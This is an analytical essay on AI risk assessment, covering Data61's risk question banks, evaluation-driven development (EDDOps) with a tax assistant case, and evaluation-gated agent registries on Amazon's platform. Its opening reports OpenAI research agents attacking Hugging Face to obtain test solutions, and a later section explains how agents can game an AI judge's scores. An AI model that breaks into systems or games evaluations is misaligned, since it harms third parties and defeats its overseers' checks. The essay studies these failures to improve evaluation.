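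OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the solutions to their test problems. Zhu describes this as an extreme case of specification gaming, achieving the measurable goal while defeating its purpose. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This implies that OpenAI had a potentially useful layer of protection but did not apply it to the research environment where the agents ran. The statement is weak evidence that the guardrails would have stopped the attack, because it is OpenAI's own claim about a hypothetical case.

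Guardrails can also block legitimate work, as they did when they stopped Hugging Face's own investigators. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own infrastructure, and did in hours what would usually take days. An average false-alarm rate would hide this problem, because guardrails that block only 2% of harmless requests can still block most of those from security teams, whose work closely resembles an attack.

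Zhu also wants sovereign control of supervision, so that the organisation or country responsible for an AI system can oversee it without depending on the system's maker. The Hugging Face case supports this, since the company could continue only because it had a model under its own control. But an attacker can run an open-weight model too. Local control also does not make a check independent. If a country supervised a foreign model with a system built on that same model, the checks would share the model's blind spots.

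## Continuous evaluation and risk assessment of the whole system

Designers need to know what might go wrong before they can place guardrails. The Data61 group's earliest tool for identifying these risks is a bank of questions to ask the people building an AI system. The group's later work on agents adds a process for evaluating a system repeatedly, before and after release, and changing it based on the results.

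### Building the question bank

*QB4AIRA* draws on five frameworks, chosen because they were widely known, came from different regions and contained actual questions about risk. They are the US AI Risk Management Framework, the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the New South Wales AI Assurance Framework and Microsoft's impact assessment guide. These yielded 382 questions, and merging those on similar topics reduced the number to 293.

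The team then sorted the questions under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability. Wellbeing received 71 questions. Contestability, people's ability to challenge an AI system's decisions, received four because only two of the five frameworks asked about it. The question bank has such gaps because it was built from existing frameworks. New South Wales's later adoption of the questions is also less impressive because the state's own framework was one of the sources.

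*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total to 245 questions, even though it added 10 from the EU's AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The number of accountability questions rose from 36 to 57, largely because of these additions. The number of wellbeing questions fell from 71 to 14, though some may have moved to other principles. Even so, the newer bank gives more weight to how an organisation manages AI, which suits it to checking compliance.

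Each question has one of three levels. On transparency, executives say at level 1 whether all users can understand the system's outcomes. At level 2, managers say whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start. At level 3, developers say whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job.

In the 2023 design, an assessor picks a principle, asks the top question in a category, and then asks more detailed questions or moves to the next category. This saves time, but an assessor who accepts a confident but mistaken answer to the top question may never reach the detailed question that would have exposed the problem. Lee and colleagues link the levels so that detailed answers act as a rough check on general ones. They acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage box-ticking and want people to back their answers with evidence.

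### Eight research projects

The team tried the questions on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation. The paper does not name the organisation, but the description fits CSIRO. The projects used AI for research in areas such as food, health and energy, and all were at an early stage.

In January and February 2023, a risk assessor interviewed each project's leader, usually with other team members, for an hour and a half. The assessor used three to five questions for each principle, mostly from levels 1 and 2. If introductions took about ten minutes, that left two to three minutes for each of the 24 to 40 questions. A second round a few months later used mainly level 3 questions to examine the risks found in the first.

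The team recorded the results in a risk register, which Lee and colleagues describe as having 26 themes. The 2023 paper, which reported the first interviews, listed 31, so the team probably reorganised the categories afterwards.

The questions led the leader of one project, which used AI to discover drugs, to consider, apparently for the first time, who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories and what the project's agreements with those universities allowed. Lee and colleagues don't reproduce the register entry, but their template shows roughly what it would have contained. The description might be "the project may share formulas it has no right to share", and the cause "unclear terms on intellectual property". The entry would also record any existing protection, the person responsible for the risk and the question that uncovered it.

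The assessor then rated the risk on a three-by-three matrix of probability and impact. In a common version, the assessor scores each from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. A medium probability and a high impact would give 2 × 3 = 6 out of 9. Another assessor who thought a dispute unlikely would give 1 × 3 = 3, and the risk might fall well down the list. The score therefore depends on the assessor's judgement, even though the group had criticised earlier frameworks for relying on subjective evaluation. The question was still valuable because it prompted the assessor to consider the agreements.

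Across the eight projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their work well. Transparency also scored poorly. Contestability appeared to be a low risk, but possibly only because systems without users had not yet made decisions for people to challenge.

The study shows that the questions fit into an ordinary risk review and can reveal something a project leader has missed. It cannot show that they work better than an experienced assessor working without them, because no project was assessed that way. The team that created the question bank also ran the assessments and judged them a success. In a stronger test, half the projects would get an unstructured interview of the same length, outsiders would rate the risks found in each group, and researchers would check a year later which problems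 had occurred.

Some participants complained that there were too many questions or that some made no sense so early in a project. The team therefore linked each question to a stage of development, a sensible change that a purely theoretical exercise might not have prompted.

A second case study, with investors, adapted 42 of the questions to assess companies and added metrics so that answers would go beyond yes or no. The project engaged 28 companies that used or developed AI. One metric is the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders. A high number could mean that its products are dangerous or that it is unusually honest, so an investor would still have to look at the incidents.

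The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, published in December 2025, gives scoring a larger role by having assessors rate risks by impact and likelihood. This helps an organisation decide what to fix first, which a list of questions does not. In the Data61 case study, the ranking came from the matrix in the register, and the 2023 question bank had no risk metrics of its own. But likelihood is hard to estimate for a new agent with no record of use, and readers can mistake a guessed score for a measurement. The two approaches work best when assessors first use questions to identify risks and then rank those risks by score.

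Both depend on what people know at the time of the assessment. The drug discovery team could describe its agreements with universities, but a team can't describe how an unreleased agent will behave with thousands of users.

### Evaluation that continues after release

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test before writing the code. The test fails at first. The programmer then writes enough code to pass it, tidies the code and moves on to the next test. This works well when the right answer is clear in advance, as with a function that adds sales tax to a price.

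An agent that gives tax advice is harder to test this way because several answers may be reasonable, the same question can produce different answers, and the law changes. For such systems, Xia and colleagues propose evaluation-driven development, which uses several measures of quality, examines both the answer and the steps behind it, and continues after release. In the November 2025 revision, this became "evaluation-driven development and operations", or EDDOps.

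The contrast is a little too neat. Software teams that write tests first can also monitor their products and add a test whenever a user finds a bug. EDDOps is new mainly in how it organises these habits for agents. Its process has four steps:

1. Plan the evaluation. The team starts from users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's initial design. It ranks scenarios by the severity of possible harm, the sensitivity of the field and how much risk the people involved will accept. It can also work backwards from a harm it wants to prevent to a threshold for each part of the agent.
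2. Develop test cases. These come from public benchmarks, specialist documents, experts and earlier failures. Language models can generate further cases for rare situations.
3. Evaluate the agent under controlled conditions and then in use. AI judges handle routine cases, and people review those that are ambiguous or high-risk.
4. Analyse the results and improve the agent, either while it is running or during redevelopment.

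The last step covers two kinds of change. While an agent is running, it can retry a failed tool, retrieve a different document or store a user's correction in its memory. During redevelopment, engineers can change the agent's guardrails, architecture or model, and test the new version before anyone uses it.

Suppose a tax assistant tells an accountant that a client can claim a deduction that ended last year. The accountant corrects it, and the assistant searches again and finds the current rule, but this fixes only that conversation. An engineer can see in the AgentOps record that the assistant had retrieved an outdated document, and can then make three longer-lasting repairs. The engineer can add a test that checks whether the assistant gives different answers about the deduction for the two years, and a guardrail that blocks any answer relying on a superseded document. The engineer can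 also change the design by adding dates to the document store, so that the assistant searches the right year's rules in the first place.

The design change is probably the best repair, because it prevents similar errors with other deductions. The test is still worth having, since a later update could bring the fault back. The guardrail may catch a document with the wrong date, provided it doesn't use that date to check whether the document is current.

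Changing the agent while it is running also creates a risk. If the assistant stores a mistaken correction from one accountant, it may repeat the error to others, and the results of its pre-release tests no longer fully apply. Xia and colleagues warn that frequent adjustments can destabilise an agent, but they do not say how much it can change before it needs testing again.

### The review and the tax assistant

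The proposal draws on a multivocal review. The March 2025 version covers 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms, based on a June 2024 search and some later additions. Two authors screened the sources independently. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement on which sources to include, but it doesn't measure whether two people would have classified the contents in the same way.

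In 125 of the 134 academic sources, evaluation took place only before deployment, compared with 12 of the 27 practitioner sources. Only 39 academic sources reported using the results to improve the design, compared with 22 practitioner sources. Xia and colleagues conclude that industry pays more attention to continuous evaluation. That may be true, but part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work, since a paper introducing a benchmark usually has no deployed product to monitor, while some tools are built solely for monitoring.

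The review divides the academic sources into 89 that use aggregate scores, 29 that check intermediate steps and 16 that do both. It also gives exactly the same split for those that evaluate models, systems or both. The two classifications could coincide, but a reporting error seems more likely.

Xia and colleagues tried the process on an assistant for Australian tax professionals, which bases its answers on documents from the Australian Taxation Office. They identified risks such as invented advice and leaked personal data, developed test cases with tax professionals and the tax office, and evaluated both the retrieved documents and the final advice. The tests revealed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, which led to changes in the retrieval process. Xia and colleagues report no scores from before and after these changes.

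More importantly, the researchers were involved mainly before deployment and only simulated live use. The case study therefore leaves out evaluation after release, the feature that most distinguishes their approach from test-driven development. They also compared the proposal with practitioners' accounts, two earlier architectures and a standard list of software quality attributes. Such comparisons can reveal omissions in a design, but they cannot show whether agents built with it fail less often.

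There is better evidence that the general idea is workable. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes a product that improved through practitioners' feedback, records of live runs and tailored evaluations. Codex, a coding agent, helped make the changes. During the tax season the product progressed from simple wage and income forms to more complicated returns, and it filled in fields more accurately. This is a company's account of its own product, and it supports feedback loops in general more than the particular steps of EDDOps. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) also describes evaluation-driven development as a growing movement, and cites the Data61 work alongside commercial and open-source tools.

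### An outside application on Amazon's platform

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, applied EDDOps to AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. Their main addition concerns the registry, a catalogue of an organisation's agents that usually just records that someone has approved them. In their version, an agent's evaluation results determine whether it can move from draft to approved and then to published, when other agents can find and use it. If a published agent's scores fall or a better version replaces it, it is deprecated and eventually retired.

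To be approved, an agent must score at least 0.90 for correctness and for tool use, with lower thresholds for helpfulness and for faithfulness to its sources. It must also respond within 15 seconds and keep its rate of harmful responses to 5% or less. That last limit is generous, since it would permit up to 500 harmful responses a month at 10,000 interactions, the monthly volume Kang and Wang use for their cost estimates.

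Kang and Wang tested six human resources agents, built from three models with two ways of hosting each. Each agent answered five prompts using invented data, for 30 runs in total. They also ran nine longer conversation scenarios.

| Model | Overall quality | Quality relative to cost | Monthly cost of use | Monthly cost of evaluation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.931 | 1.11 | $84.00 | $2.10 | Published |
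| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.908 | 3.24 | $28.00 | $2.10 | Published |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.859 | 4.48 | $19.20 | $2.10 | Approved but not published |

Nova Pro scored 0.733 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the threshold of 0.70, but only 0.22 in longer conversations. A team that tested only single questions would have released an agent that was of little help in longer conversations. This supports EDDOps's emphasis on using several kinds of evaluation.

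The application also shows that a gate can fail. One of the Nova Pro agents scored 0.800 for correctness in the first evaluation, yet the results list it as passing a gate that requires 0.90. A later table gives Nova Pro a score of 1.000. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, a registry meant to act only on evidence should have blocked the first result.

Five prompts are also too few for such a precise threshold. If each answer is either right or wrong, an agent needs all five right to score at least 0.90. An agent that is right 70% of the time would pass about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), while one that is right 90% of the time would fail about four times in ten. Kang and Wang acknowledge that they were validating an architecture and that real use would require larger datasets and formal statistical tests.

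They also did not observe an agent getting worse in use. They tested the check for overdue evaluations by changing the dates in the records, and they simulated the demotion of a published agent. Their application, like the tax assistant, leaves the later part of the cycle largely untested.

The gates also assess each agent separately, although the registry exists partly so that agents can call one another. The Gradient Institute (2025) warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. A payroll agent might correctly follow an instruction from a leave agent that had misunderstood the employee. Catching this would require testing the two together, and the number of possible pairs rises from 15 with six agents to 4,950 with 100.

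### Cost, judges and the danger of chasing the score

Kang and Wang describe the cost of evaluation as negligible. Their estimate of $2.10 a month covers an AI judge applying ten measures to five prompts, four times a month. With 500 prompts, it would be $210, two and a half times the cost of using the Sonnet agent. The estimate also leaves out the experts who write test cases and the people who approve each agent, who would probably cost far more than the judge. Evaluation may still be worth the money for an agent that advises on employment law, but the $2.10 estimate isn't enough to establish that.

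The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an Anthropic model graded two other Anthropic models and one from Amazon. It may have been fair, but a human check of its scores would make the ranking more convincing. AI judges can do well on clear-cut tasks, as one did in the Guardian Agent Bench study, but Xia and colleagues warn that they can inherit biases from their training data and miss problems with reasoning or ethics. They address this by sending uncertain cases to people, but that doesn't catch mistakes the judge makes with confidence, such as approving outdated tax advice.

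An agent that improves in response to its evaluations can also learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work. Suppose the judge tends to give higher marks to tax advice with more citations. Engineers try several versions of the assistant and keep the one with the highest score, which cites more documents, relevant or not. Repeatedly selecting for the score is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it and the agent doesn't understand that it is being evaluated.

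The Amazon application has a milder version of the problem. Kang and Wang suggest that an agent looking for help could choose among published agents by their quality relative to cost. Nova Pro ranks first on that measure by a wide margin, even though it performs poorly in longer conversations. Only the separate gate for those conversations kept it off the list of published agents.

Developers can reduce the danger by hiding some test cases from the engineers who tune the agent and regularly replacing those cases. If scores rise only on the cases the engineers can see, the agent has probably overfitted to them. People should also review a random sample of the answers the judge confidently approved, because a flaw in the measure would otherwise go unnoticed there.
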